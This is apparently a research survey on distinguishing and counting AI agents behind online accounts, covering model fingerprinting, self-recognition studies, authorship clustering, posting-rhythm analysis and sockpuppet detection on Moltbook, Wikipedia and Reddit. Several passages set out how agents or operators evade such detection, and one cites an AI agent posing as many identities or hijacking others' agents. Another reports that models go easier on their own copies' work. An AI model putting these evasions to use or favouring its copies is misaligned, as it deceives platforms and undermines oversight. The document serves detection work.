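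The personas did change what the articles covered. On Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning author used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand tokens than the conservative one. The researchers found 37 clear differences of this kind on three historical topics, mostly on the two politically contested ones, but only six on quantum physics and the manga series *One Piece*. An observer might therefore be able to tell two such agents apart when they discuss colonial history but not when they discuss physics.

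An operator can probably make two copies look far less alike by prompting with a writing sample than with an adjective. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models 500 words of human writing and asked them to continue in the same style. Most of the 16 models drifted in similar directions, towards more informational and explicit prose, but some settings reproduced the original style very closely.

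G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, measured something close to *D* for 22 personas on Llama-3.1-70B. The experiment compared how well the model predicted a persona's text when prompted as that persona and when given no persona. The difference was near zero for the librarian and the professor, and large for the pirate and the dragon. A few sentences may therefore be enough to distinguish a pirate from the default assistant, but a professor could post for months without becoming distinguishable.

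### Questioning the copies directly

An observer who can question an agent can test it directly instead of waiting for revealing posts. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) identifies different configurations of a model by asking for random sequences made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Small changes in a model's settings alter the patterns in its answers. The method converts each answer to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics, many of them from a standard test suite for random number generators. A classifier then compares the results with those from known configurations.

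The test covered 237 configurations of 25 open models, which differed in system prompt, temperature (how random the word choice is) and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). The method identified the right configuration 60.1% of the time after eight questions, 76.6% after 32 and 82.6% after 64, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. LLMmap, an existing tool for identifying models, reached at most 33.4%, even after retraining for this task. Its designers built it to recognise a model whatever its settings, and so to ignore the differences between configurations.

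Richardeau and colleagues call each configuration an "instance", so their test would count two running copies with identical settings as one. Of the settings they varied, the system prompt was the hardest to identify. The method named the wrong prompt about 25% as often as random choice would, and the wrong model 1% as often. Its recognition rate was 86% for a prompt designed to make models more harmful, but only 57% for a conservative persona and 55% for a liberal one.

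The classifier did worse on configurations it had never seen. When about a tenth of the configurations were new, the method flagged 41% of the samples from new ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In nine out of ten cases, the new configuration differed in just one setting from the known one that the classifier picked. An operator who rewrites an agent's prompt creates a new configuration of this kind. The method also relies on honest answers, and an agent with a code tool could run a proper random number generator instead.

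Operators can also create differences on purpose. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes steering two variants of one model by altering their internal activations as they write, then training a classifier to sort their texts. Steering changes the output probabilities, so the limit on identical copies doesn't apply, but only someone who controls how the model runs can steer it.

### Whether a model can recognise its own writing

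Earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own output, so an agent may be no better placed than an outsider to know what it wrote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of these studies found a clear ability, while another found that models picked whichever answer they rated best.

Newer experiments suggest that both findings are partly right. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models had to either pick their own answer from a pair or decide whether a single answer was theirs. They did better with pairs, and better when the answers appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

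When models compared pairs of answers, their choice of which was their own closely matched their choice of which was better. They recognised their own text almost perfectly when the other answer came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Some real recognition remained after allowing for quality. In the easiest format, the researchers estimated how each model would do against a rival of equal quality, and 17 of 23 models and settings were clearly above chance.

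In these experiments, "its own writing" means text from the same model. The researchers collected the answers first and then showed them to the model in new conversations, so the instance asked to say "mine" or "not mine" had written none of them. St. Amand and colleagues note that they did not explore the difference between the same instance and the same model family.

Persona also affects whether a model recognizes text as its own, and it can matter more than the weights. G. asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written each of a set of one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its default summaries, 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian, 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate, and near zero for those written by people. When it answered as a pirate, it gave a probability of 0.97 for summaries it had written as a dragon. The model seems to be judging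 whether a text sounds like its current persona.

Another signal appears even when no one asks the model a question. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five open models the same prompts and then had each model read all the answers. Every model was more certain about what would come next when it read its own answers than when it read another model's. This effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. This signal also depends on the model rather than the individual copy, since any copy with the same weights makes the same predictions when it reads the same text in the same context.

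One of their experiments comes closer to private knowledge. They asked Llama to think of a food, then began its answer with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model often reported that someone else had begun the answer, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. The researchers then replaced the model's stored calculations for the question with those from a question specifically about haggis, and the probability dropped below 0.01 in four of the five topics. The model had apparently been comparing the answer with a plan it formed while reading the question.

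Such a plan still wouldn't distinguish an instance from its copy. The stored calculations depend only on the weights and the text, so a copy that reads the same question forms the same plan. G. and Lindsey also found that chat-trained models tend to settle on the same topic across runs. If the answer came from a copy instead of an experimenter, it would usually be about the expected food, so comparing it with the plan wouldn't show that a copy had written it.

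A conversation also contains labels that separate the user's messages from the model's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026) found that 13 of the 25 open models it examined internally mark messages in the model's role. The model need not have written the text in that role. If the ferry company's software gave a replacement orchestrator the full transcript of the one that crashed, the replacement would probably treat its predecessor's messages as its own.

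An agent's own account is poor evidence of which instance acted. Two copies with the same context have the same probability of answering "yes" when asked whether they wrote a post. If their contexts differ, an agent may still judge by whether the post's style matches its own. For example, if a ferry company's Claude agent posts a false sailing time and an investigator shows the post to a hotel's Claude agent, the hotel's agent might confess because the post reads like Claude. An agent that kept a note of what it posted can answer more reliably, but its answer is then only as trustworthy as the note. Anyone who can edit the memory file, or copy it to another agent, can change what an agent reports.

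When judging work, models may favour copies of themselves as well as other peers, and they can do so without knowing which copy wrote a text. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, the models also became more likely to prefer it. The ferry company's Claude fact-checker might judge the Claude orchestrator's work less strictly than its Qwen counterpart would.

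## Counting the agents behind one account

Outsiders can't look up how many agents are behind an account, so they have to estimate the number from what the agents wrote and when and how regularly they were active. This evidence can sometimes show that at least two agents took part, but it can rarely rule out others, because fifty matching copies taking turns can read like one writer.

The count also depends on whether we count systems, instances, or instances running at the same time. The ferry company had one working system, which used four instances on the night its orchestrator crashed, but never more than three at once.

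### Cutting up a text and grouping the pieces

To estimate the number of agents from text alone, an observer usually splits the text wherever the author seems to change (style-change detection), then groups the pieces by style (author clustering) and counts the groups. Forum posts are already separate, so they only need grouping, unless several agents worked on the same post.

Most of the tests described here come from PAN, a workshop series on text forensics that began in 2007. Its 2017 competition included author clustering, in which programs had to group paragraphs by author without being given the number of authors. A typical problem had 20 paragraphs of about 50 words each, by about six authors. *Overview of the Author Identification Task at PAN-2017* (Tschuggnall, Stamatatos and colleagues, 2017) suggests that author clustering could help find accounts that several people use.

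Most entrants measured how similar each pair of paragraphs was, then chose the number of groups, often using the silhouette coefficient. For each paragraph, *a* is its average distance from the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance from the paragraphs in the nearest other group. The paragraph's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. The score is close to 1 if the paragraph fits its own group much better than any other, and negative if it fits another group better. The program tries two groups, then three, and so on, and keeps the number with the highest average score.

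The winning entry used the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them. The index doesn't work for a single group, because there is no other group to compare it with. An investigator who relies on it will always find at least two authors, and so needs a separate test of whether there was more than one author.

The organisers scored the groupings with B-cubed F, for which 1 is perfect. It combines two averages over all the paragraphs: the share of the paragraphs in a paragraph's group that have the same author as it, and the share of that author's paragraphs that are in the group. The best of six entries scored 0.573. Treating every paragraph as the work of a different author scored 0.456. Finding where authors changed within a document was also difficult. The best of three programs scored 0.323, against 0.289 for cutting each document into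 a random number of equal pieces.

Entrants in the 2019 competition had to estimate the number of authors directly. *Overview of the Style Change Detection Task at PAN 2019* (Zangerle, Tschuggnall and colleagues, 2019) describes the test documents, which had one to five authors and were built from text on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Each document covered one narrow subject, so that a change of subject would not reveal a change of author. The better of the two entries correctly distinguished single-author documents from multi-author ones 84.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for informed guessing.

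Neither entry was much better at counting authors than informed guessing, which scored 0.856 on an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. The entry that had done well at spotting multiple authors scored 0.865, slightly worse than guessing, and the other scored 0.809.

These results are old. According to *Better Call Claude* (2025), early entrants chose style features by hand, and neural networks took over from the late 2010s. Modern methods would probably group texts better, but the competitions no longer test grouping. *PAN CLEF2021 Style Change Detection Task* (2021) still defined the task as finding both the number of authors and the places where they change. In the 2026 competition, entrants only have to find the places, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026).

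Programs have become much better at finding where the author of a text changes. In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) converted each sentence into embeddings from two language models, one of which they had trained to place texts by the same author close together. A classifier then compared neighbouring sentences to predict whether the author had changed. Including several sentences on each side usually helped, since one short sentence contains little evidence of style. The table gives macro F1 for their best system on two PAN collections.

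| Documents | Authors write about different topics | Same topic, moderately similar styles | Same topic, very similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Fan fiction | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The fan fiction scores may be slightly inflated, because Sung and colleagues used the same texts to tune the system. They also suspect that the Reddit scores partly reflect telltale transition words. In a further test on five kinds of writing, they found instructions the hardest, with a best F1 of 0.69, because people tend to write instructions in much the same way. Many agents' status reports and summaries also follow fixed patterns.

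Knowing where the author changes doesn't determine how many authors there are. Three changes could mean four authors who each wrote one passage, or two who alternated. In general, *c* changes can come from any number of authors from two to *c* + 1, so an observer still has to work out which passages share an author.

The gap between the first column and the others also shows how much these systems depend on topic. This is a problem for counting agents because an operator often gives different jobs to copies of the same model. If the ferry company's contractor has one subagent check fares and another check tides, the text will probably fall into two groups, and the count will be right. But a single agent that checks fares in the morning and tides in the afternoon could produce the same two groups. Sung and colleagues note that existing test collections leave out co-authors who try to produce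 one smooth text, as an orchestrator usually does when it combines its subagents' drafts.

### Dividing up text from copies of one model

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which agent wrote each part of a text when all the agents ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Teams of four to six agents passed messages along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. The researchers then joined the agents' replies into one text without names. They compared several existing methods with their own, which marks each agent's output with a secret key. The table shows the share of tokens that the existing methods assigned to the right agent, with ranges covering the three ways of passing messages.

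| Method | Help it received | Four agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal guessing | Number of agents | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | Number of agents | 31–32% | 19–21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Number of agents | 28–30% | 20–22% |
| Cutting at simple separators | Number of segments | 61–71% | 45–63% |
| Hidden Markov model | A prototype of each agent's writing | 75–76% | 73–77% |

The two language models did little better than guessing. Both date from 2025, so current models might do better. But the task was easier than a real investigation, because the prompt included the number of agents and the fact that each had written something. Splitting the text at simple separators worked much better, even though it ignores style. This suggests that the layout contained clues to where messages began and ended, and that the language models made little use of them.

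A hidden Markov model treats the current author as an unknown state that changes from time to time. It scores how closely each stretch of text resembles each agent's prototype and penalises switching agents, since otherwise it would switch every few words. An algorithm then finds the sequence of agents with the best total score. The method worked about as well for six agents as for four.

Nian and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the prototypes. If the prototypes came from text already known to be each agent's, an outsider looking at an unfamiliar account would have nothing comparable. None of the methods in the table had to estimate the number of agents, so even the 73–77% doesn't show that anyone could count copies of one model from their text.

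### Sessions open at the same time

A vendor or operator with session records can count overlapping sessions without analyzing the text. If two sessions are open at 09:30 and each needs its own running instance, at least two instances are running then. The total number of instances is therefore at least the largest number of sessions open at once.

Suppose an account has these three sessions:

| Session | Start | End |
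|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00 | 09:40 |
| B | 09:25 | 10:10 |
| C | 10:00 | 10:30 |

The maximum is the highest value of a running total that adds one at each session's start and subtracts one at each end, in time order. The total rises to two at 09:25, falls to one at 09:40, returns to two at 10:00 and drops to zero by 10:30. It never reaches three, so the records prove only that there were at least two instances. One could have handled A and then C while another handled B. If C had started at 09:30, all three sessions would have overlapped for ten minutes, and the minimum number of instances would be three.

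This minimum can be far below the true number of instances. Fifty subagents that run one after another never overlap, so the method gives a count of one. A single session can also contain several instances, as when Claude's vendor logged the ferry company's orchestrator and its Claude subagent together. If "agent" means a whole working system, the count can instead be higher than the number of agents, because one system can run several instances at once.

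Bad records can make the count too high. A crashed program may leave its session marked as open long after the instance has stopped, so the replacement's session appears to overlap with it. Combining logs from machines whose clocks disagree can also create false overlaps. In the example, sessions A and B overlap by 15 minutes, so a clock error of that size could account for the entire overlap.

Counting overlapping actions is much less reliable than counting sessions. A single model reply can contain several tool calls, and the harness can run them all at once. If the ferry company's orchestrator looks up the tides at six ports, the tide website may receive six requests in the same second, all from one instance. An agent can also leave a long download running while it writes a post. Someone who sees only the requests might count six agents in the first case and two in the second, although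 each involved only one.

The speed of an account's posts has the same weakness. A program can save up posts that one instance wrote over an hour and send them together, so two long posts a second apart don't require two writers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found this kind of burst on Moltbook. Among the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their 40-day study, 26% of the gaps between actions were under a second. The busiest agent had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Gaps that short show that software was sending the posts, but not how many instances wrote them.

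The total amount of text is sometimes a better guide. Suppose one instance can write at most 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour. If an account publishes a million tokens that its agents wrote within the last hour, it needed at least three instances. The observer must be sure that the text was written within that hour and that a model wrote it, since a script can fill in a template thousands of times without using a model.

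Websites may be able to tell some agents apart by the timing of their requests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the request timing of several web agents. Claude's requests were fast and consistent across repeated trials, Gemini's were slow but evenly spaced, and ChatGPT's varied most. AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building agents, had the longest gaps between browser events, probably because it called its model before every action. A mix of fast and slow visits under one login could therefore suggest that two products were using the account. Two Claude agents would be harder to tell apart because they would probably have the same pace.

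### The rhythm of posts

Timing can also be informative when the sessions are hidden. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, known as its heartbeat, and the agent then checks the site and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas one told to post by a person will post at irregular times.

Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. It is 0 when every interval is the same and about 1 when posts arrive completely at random. Li excluded comments because agents often write them in reaction to something. Accounts below 0.5 were labeled autonomous and those above 1 human-influenced. Of the accounts Li could classify, 15.3% were labeled autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced.

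An agent with a regular heartbeat can still post irregularly, because it may not post every time it wakes. If it posts on a random fraction *p* of its heartbeats, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). Li gives the heartbeat as at least four hours, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a default of 30 minutes. An agent that wakes every half hour and posts one time in eight will average a post every four hours. Its coefficient will be 0.94, close to the value for random posting, even though no person is involved.

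Automated agents can be more irregular than that. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for their 100 busy agents, and 99 were above 0.7, their threshold for irregular timing. Yet these agents acted so fast that software was almost certainly running them. They worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient. The analysis included comments, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Li's, but they show that irregular timing is poor evidence of human involvement.

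Li's main evidence for the method comes from Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach. When the site reopened on 3 February, owners had to reconnect every agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first, as one would expect if their owners were paying closer attention.

This test has several problems. Autonomous agents also needed a person to reconnect them, so a quick return shows that the owner was attentive, but not that they were dictating posts. The paper also contradicts itself by stating elsewhere that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did. It gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in its methods section are about 68 hours apart.

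A more serious problem is that the shutdown could make a regular agent look irregular. Suppose an agent has 19 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, when the site was down. Its mean interval is six hours and the standard deviation is about 8.7 hours, so its coefficient of variation is 1.45 and the method would classify it as human-influenced. Li mentions removing intervals of less than a second, but not the gap left by the shutdown.

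All accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown would have this gap in their records, unlike accounts that joined later. If many of the early returners were older accounts, the gap alone could explain much of the difference. Li also classified accounts over shorter periods. In two windows after the reopening, which did not include the gap, 47.9% and then 39.3% of accounts were regular, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Some of that difference may be because irregularities have less time to appear in a short window.

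Other signs of human influence did not support the classification. Li checked whether irregular accounts used more promotional language, phrases that reported a finished task, or exaggerated talk about being an AI. The association was weak (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) and not statistically significant (P = 0.20). The characteristics of the owners' X accounts were not significantly associated with timing either. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence, but the results would also be expected if one or both measures did not capture human influence at all. Deciding between these explanations would require a set of accounts known to be under human direction.

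### Regular agents that share an account

Li's method treats each account as one agent. If several agents post under the same name, the coefficient of variation describes their combined schedule. Suppose two agents each post every four hours, the second an hour after the first. The intervals on the account alternate between one hour and three. Their average is two hours and their standard deviation is one hour, so the coefficient is 0.5, although it would be 0 for either agent alone.

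The result depends on the offset between the agents' schedules. If two agents each post every *T* hours, and the second posts *d* hours after the first, the coefficient is |1 − 2*d*/*T*|. The table shows some cases with a four-hour schedule.

| Agents on the account | Repeating intervals | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 h | 0 |
| Two, 2 hours apart | 2 h, 2 h | 0 |
| Two, 1 hour apart | 1 h, 3 h | 0.5 |
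| Two, 15 minutes apart | 15 min, 3 h 45 min | 0.88 |
| Three, 10 minutes apart | 10 min, 10 min, 3 h 40 min | 1.24 |

Two agents whose combined posts are evenly spaced look exactly like one agent that posts twice as often. Three agents whose schedules fall close together produce a pattern irregular enough for Li's method to class them as human-influenced, even if no human has intervened since they started.

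Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a general result that merging many independent streams of events produces approximately random arrivals. An account shared by dozens of agents on unrelated schedules would therefore have a coefficient of about 1, whether or not each agent was regular. A coefficient near 1 could come from one person, one agent that often skips its turn, or many agents that each keep a regular schedule.

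An observer who suspects several schedules can look for them in the times of the posts instead of the gaps between them. Suppose an account posts at midnight, 01:00, 04:00, 05:00, 08:00 and 09:00. Dividing the day into four-hour blocks and overlaying them reveals two schedules, one at the start of each block and one an hour later. This still works if an agent sometimes skips its turn, because its remaining posts fall in the same place. An observer who doesn't know the length of the cycle can try several and see which one groups the posts most tightly, though trying many on a short record will eventually produce a pattern by chance.

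The schedules must also be far enough apart to distinguish. The time an agent takes to read the site and write a post varies, so two agents that wake a few seconds apart will look like one. With a half-hour heartbeat, only a few schedules can be told apart.

Two clear schedules show that there were two timers, but not necessarily two agents, since one agent could have a timer for writing posts and another for sharing links. Different model fingerprints on the two schedules would make two agents more likely but not certain, because one agent can use several models.

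## Finding many accounts run by one operator

*An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) defines a sockpuppet as an account whose operator runs at least one other account, and calls the operator a puppetmaster. This definition includes multiple accounts that one person runs openly, although the word usually means accounts that pose as separate people. Sockpuppetry, which lets one person pass for a group, is the reverse of account sharing, where several agents can pass for one individual.

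The contractor's Moltbook profiles for the ferry company and the hotel are both sockpuppets under the broad definition, though they serve different clients and need not deceive anyone. If the contractor added twenty profiles posing as satisfied ferry passengers, those would be sockpuppets in the usual sense.

Security researchers call a large-scale version of this a Sybil attack, in which an attacker registers many fake identities to gain influence over a system (Alharbi, Dong and colleagues, *Social Media Identity Deception Detection*, 2021). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term to a single AI agent that poses as many, for example to manipulate a reputation system or fake a consensus. Such an agent may also take over agents that belong to other people. The hijacked agents' accounts then have different owners but one controller, so ownership records alone won't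 reveal the link.

### Signs that two accounts share an operator

People who run several accounts tend to write similarly on all of them. In one Wikipedia case, an editor and a suspected second account both left out the space after a full stop. Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, converted such habits into numerical features and trained a classifier on the differences between pairs of editors. They tested it on 623 pairs, of which Wikipedia had confirmed 305 as sockpuppet cases. The classifier reached an F-measure of 73%, using discussion-page comments that averaged 529 characters.

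Behaviour can reveal more than writing style about whether accounts share an operator. Kumar and colleagues studied 2.9 million users of nine discussion communities, including those of CNN and Breitbart. They had no list of known sockpuppets, so they looked for accounts that posted in the same discussion from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other, and did so in at least three discussions. They first excluded the busiest 5% of IP addresses, because a whole office or country may share one, and the 5% of accounts that used the most addresses. This method identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

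On average, these pairs posted together in 6.57 comment threads, compared with 0.33 for random pairs of ordinary users. They voted on each other's posts 9.35 times, compared with 0.40, and almost always favourably. The less active account did most of this voting. But only 30% of sockpuppets supported their partner's arguments. Another 10% argued against their partner, sometimes so badly that they may have been trying to discredit the opposing view, and 60% did neither. A search for accounts that agree with one another would therefore miss most sockpuppets.

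Kumar and colleagues then trained classifiers on activity, writing and the community's reactions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.68 at deciding whether a single account was a sockpuppet. They scored 0.91 at finding a known sockpuppet's partner, and about 0.86 when they used activity alone. Part of the success at finding partners is circular, because the researchers had used shared discussions and close timing to identify the pairs.

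Reply patterns across a whole site give further clues. Users who exchange replies with a sockpuppet are slightly more likely to have replied to one another than those who exchange replies with an ordinary user. The average clustering score, which measures this, was 0.52 for sockpuppets and 0.49 for similar ordinary users, a difference too small to identify an individual account as a sockpuppet.

Platforms also have private data, which puppetmasters seem to disguise less carefully. The email addresses of sockpuppet pairs were 50% more similar than those of ordinary users, while their public display names were only 25% more similar. IP addresses also help, but they identify a connection rather than a person. With AI agents, an address may belong to a cloud company that hosts many unrelated operators, and one operator can rent servers at many addresses.

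### A Wikipedia investigation

Wikipedia combines these kinds of evidence in a fixed order. Suppose two accounts keep adding praise for the ferry company to an article and back each other in disputes about it. Solorio and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. An editor files a case, listing behavioural evidence such as shared topics, similar vandalism, the times of edits, when the accounts were created and how they voted in disagreements.
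2. An administrator, who has the power to block accounts, examines this evidence. The administrator then confirms the case, rejects it or asks for a technical check.
3. If the behavioural evidence is strong and a check is needed, a CheckUser compares private records such as IP addresses. CheckUsers are editors with special access to this information.
4. If the case is confirmed, the sockpuppet receives an indefinite block. The administrator decides whether to block the main account too.

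The order protects privacy and ensures that two strangers won't face a case just because they share an office connection. Following it takes a lot of skilled work, so researchers have tried to automate parts of the process.

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) addressed the shortage of text in a typical case. They collected 23,610 past investigations and kept the 13,549 with enough edits, using 12,194 for training and 1,355 for testing. Each case contained edits by confirmed sockpuppets and edits that other people made to the same articles in the same period. The classifier's only inputs were the article's title and the short message in which an editor describes a change.

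In each test case, the classifier learned from edits by the operator's most active account and by innocent editors, then had to identify edits by the operator's other accounts. Earlier studies had trained on a mixture of the operator's accounts, so the training data revealed any attempt to vary the writing between them.

Meta-learning prepares a general model to adapt quickly to a new investigation. The program copies the general model, trains the copy briefly on one past investigation, and moves the general model's settings a fifth of the way towards the copy's. After thousands of investigations, the general model should need only a few examples to learn a new operator's habits.

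| Measure | Same classifier without meta-learning | With meta-learning | Best possible from these messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Precision (share of flagged edits that were by sockpuppets) | 60% | 69% | 95% |
| Recall (share of sockpuppet edits flagged) | 70% | 71% | 82% |

The last column falls short of perfect because about a quarter of the edits had no message. Meta-learning mainly reduced false accusations, but about three in ten flagged edits still came from innocent editors. Sockpuppets made a third of the edits in the data, a far larger share than on Wikipedia as a whole.

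Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the method can't replace human investigators, though it could add evidence to a case or suggest where to open one. They also note that some editors have good reasons for a second account, such as staying safe while editing politically contentious articles. They did not test the method on edits written by AI.

### Coordination on Moltbook

Moltbook's owner records show that many agents can have one owner, but outsiders have had to look for signs of shared control in public activity. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for four such signs in the activity of 27,270 agents during the site's first nine days. They found at least one in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%.

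| Sign | Result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical posts under different names | 4,300 repeated texts, posted 20,211 times in all | Unrelated agents used the same template or command |
| Activity at the same times | 160 pairs | Agents had the same schedule or reacted to the same events |
| Names that differ only by a number | 301 groups | Owners added numbers because a name was taken |
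| Replies to an agent's own posts | 1,183 agents | The agent was continuing its own thread |

To measure shared timing, the researchers divided the record into 10-minute windows. For each pair of agents, they divided the number of windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. They counted pairs that scored above 0.5. The highest score was 0.95, for VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, which were both active in 61 of the 64 windows in which at least one was.

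The 13.7% figure is too high as a measure of linked accounts because it includes agents that reply to themselves, which is no evidence of a second account. If none of these agents showed any other sign of a link, removing them all would leave 2,551 agents, or 9.4%. The true share of agents with a sign of a link is between 9.4% and 13.7%, and some of those links will be accidental.

The most repeated post, a command for minting (creating) units of a crypto token called CLAW, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the site's largest coordinated operation, but unrelated owners who wanted the token could have posted the same text, because a minting command has to follow a set format. The largest group of numbered names, 141 agents called "coalition_node_" followed by a number, is harder to explain by chance.

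Li also treats numbered names as a sign that one operator registered the accounts in a batch. The names don't show whether that operator still controls the accounts, and an operator can easily avoid the pattern by using a script to give every agent a different name.

Timing provided stronger evidence in another case. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 32.4% of the comments Li collected. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their activity was on 5 February 2026. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script that worked through the posts in order.

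Their writing was less conclusive. Two comments from the same account in this group had an average similarity of 0.157, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.258 for other accounts on the site. Li sees this unusual variety as evidence against a single operator, or as a sign that the operator varied the prompts. However, comments from two different accounts in the group were about as similar, at 0.160. A single source feeding all four accounts would produce this result, but unrelated accounts might score about the same.

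The four accounts had almost stopped commenting by the following day. Other prolific commenters appeared and posted at different intervals, including one that usually posted every three seconds. A detector looking for 12-second gaps would have missed them.

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) used a broader test, recording a coordination episode whenever at least five agents commented or voted on the same item within ten minutes. Over 30 days they found 5,479 episodes involving posts, with an average of nearly nine agents acting over four minutes. Many of these agents may have had no connection. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median time before a Moltbook post's first comment was 16 seconds, so five agents could easily find a popular post independently.

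Mukherjee and colleagues advise treating coordination as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as proof of bad intent, because fan communities and grassroots campaigns can produce the same pattern. The study's labels for suspicious activity came from Moltbook's own spam flags combined with bursts of engagement, and nobody checked the labels independently.

The largest group of agents with a shared owner in Mukherjee and colleagues' data also seems to be harmless. The X handle of Moltbook's creator was attached to 2,328 of the 11,874 agents. The researchers say the creator used these agents for maintenance and testing. The site may also have filled in that handle by default, since it appeared beside all ten agents whose posts drew the most comments.

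No other handle had more than four agents. The records suggest that hardly anyone else ran several agents, which is hard to reconcile with the 301 groups of numbered names that Zhang and colleagues found. The results may differ because the two studies covered different samples, and also because operators can register agents through separate X accounts or leave them unclaimed.

### How language models mislead these methods

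In the study by Kumar and colleagues, people who ran several accounts wrote similarly across them and differently from other people. Language models weaken both patterns. Unrelated operators who use the same model produce similar text, so their accounts can be mistaken for one operator's (a false merge). One operator can also give each account its own prompt, writing sample or model, which can make the accounts look unrelated (a false split).

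A model fingerprint is weak evidence of who runs an account, especially if the model is popular. Suppose 40% of accounts on a site use Claude, and every operator uses just one model. Two accounts with the same operator have a 40% chance of both using Claude, while two unrelated accounts have a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4). Finding Claude's fingerprint on both accounts therefore multiplies the odds of a shared operator by only 2.5. For a model that 1% of accounts use, the factor is 100, but operators who want to avoid detection can choose a common model.

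In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on AI-written campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels during a period that included the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. They then inserted their own campaigns, so they knew exactly which messages were part of those campaigns.

Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts failed when the campaign reworded its messages, spread them out in time or left out the links. Comparing the meaning of messages worked better. It found loud campaigns even when the messages were in different languages, but it missed quiet ones and raised false alarms more often for some political perspectives than for others. People who share a cause tend to say similar things, so such a detector can mistake a political movement for a single operator.

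The researchers also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts for every channel. All the detectors failed there because the ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so a campaign of similar posts no longer stood out. Moltbook is probably more varied than the simulation, since its agents use many models and prompts. Even so, a detector that works on human forums may do worse on a site where AI writes most of the text.

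Between May and July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public German-language wiki for software developers. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) counted 3,103 names in the wiki's edit history and estimated that they came from about 876 separate runs of the evaluation. The wiki's request log contained 7,254 names, many of which had never saved a page. OpenAI acknowledged the incident, so we know that these thousands of names had one operator.

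The similarities between those names are still poor evidence of a common plan. Lütje cites a study that modelled each agent as copying the pages, names and wording it could see. Copying alone reproduced how the agents crowded onto a few pages. Agents with different operators could converge in the same way if they read the same site. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control.

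### The r/changemyview experiment

A secret experiment on Reddit shows how AI-written sockpuppets can operate among people. Members of the forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there to test whether AI could change people's minds. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them.

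The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes some that claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

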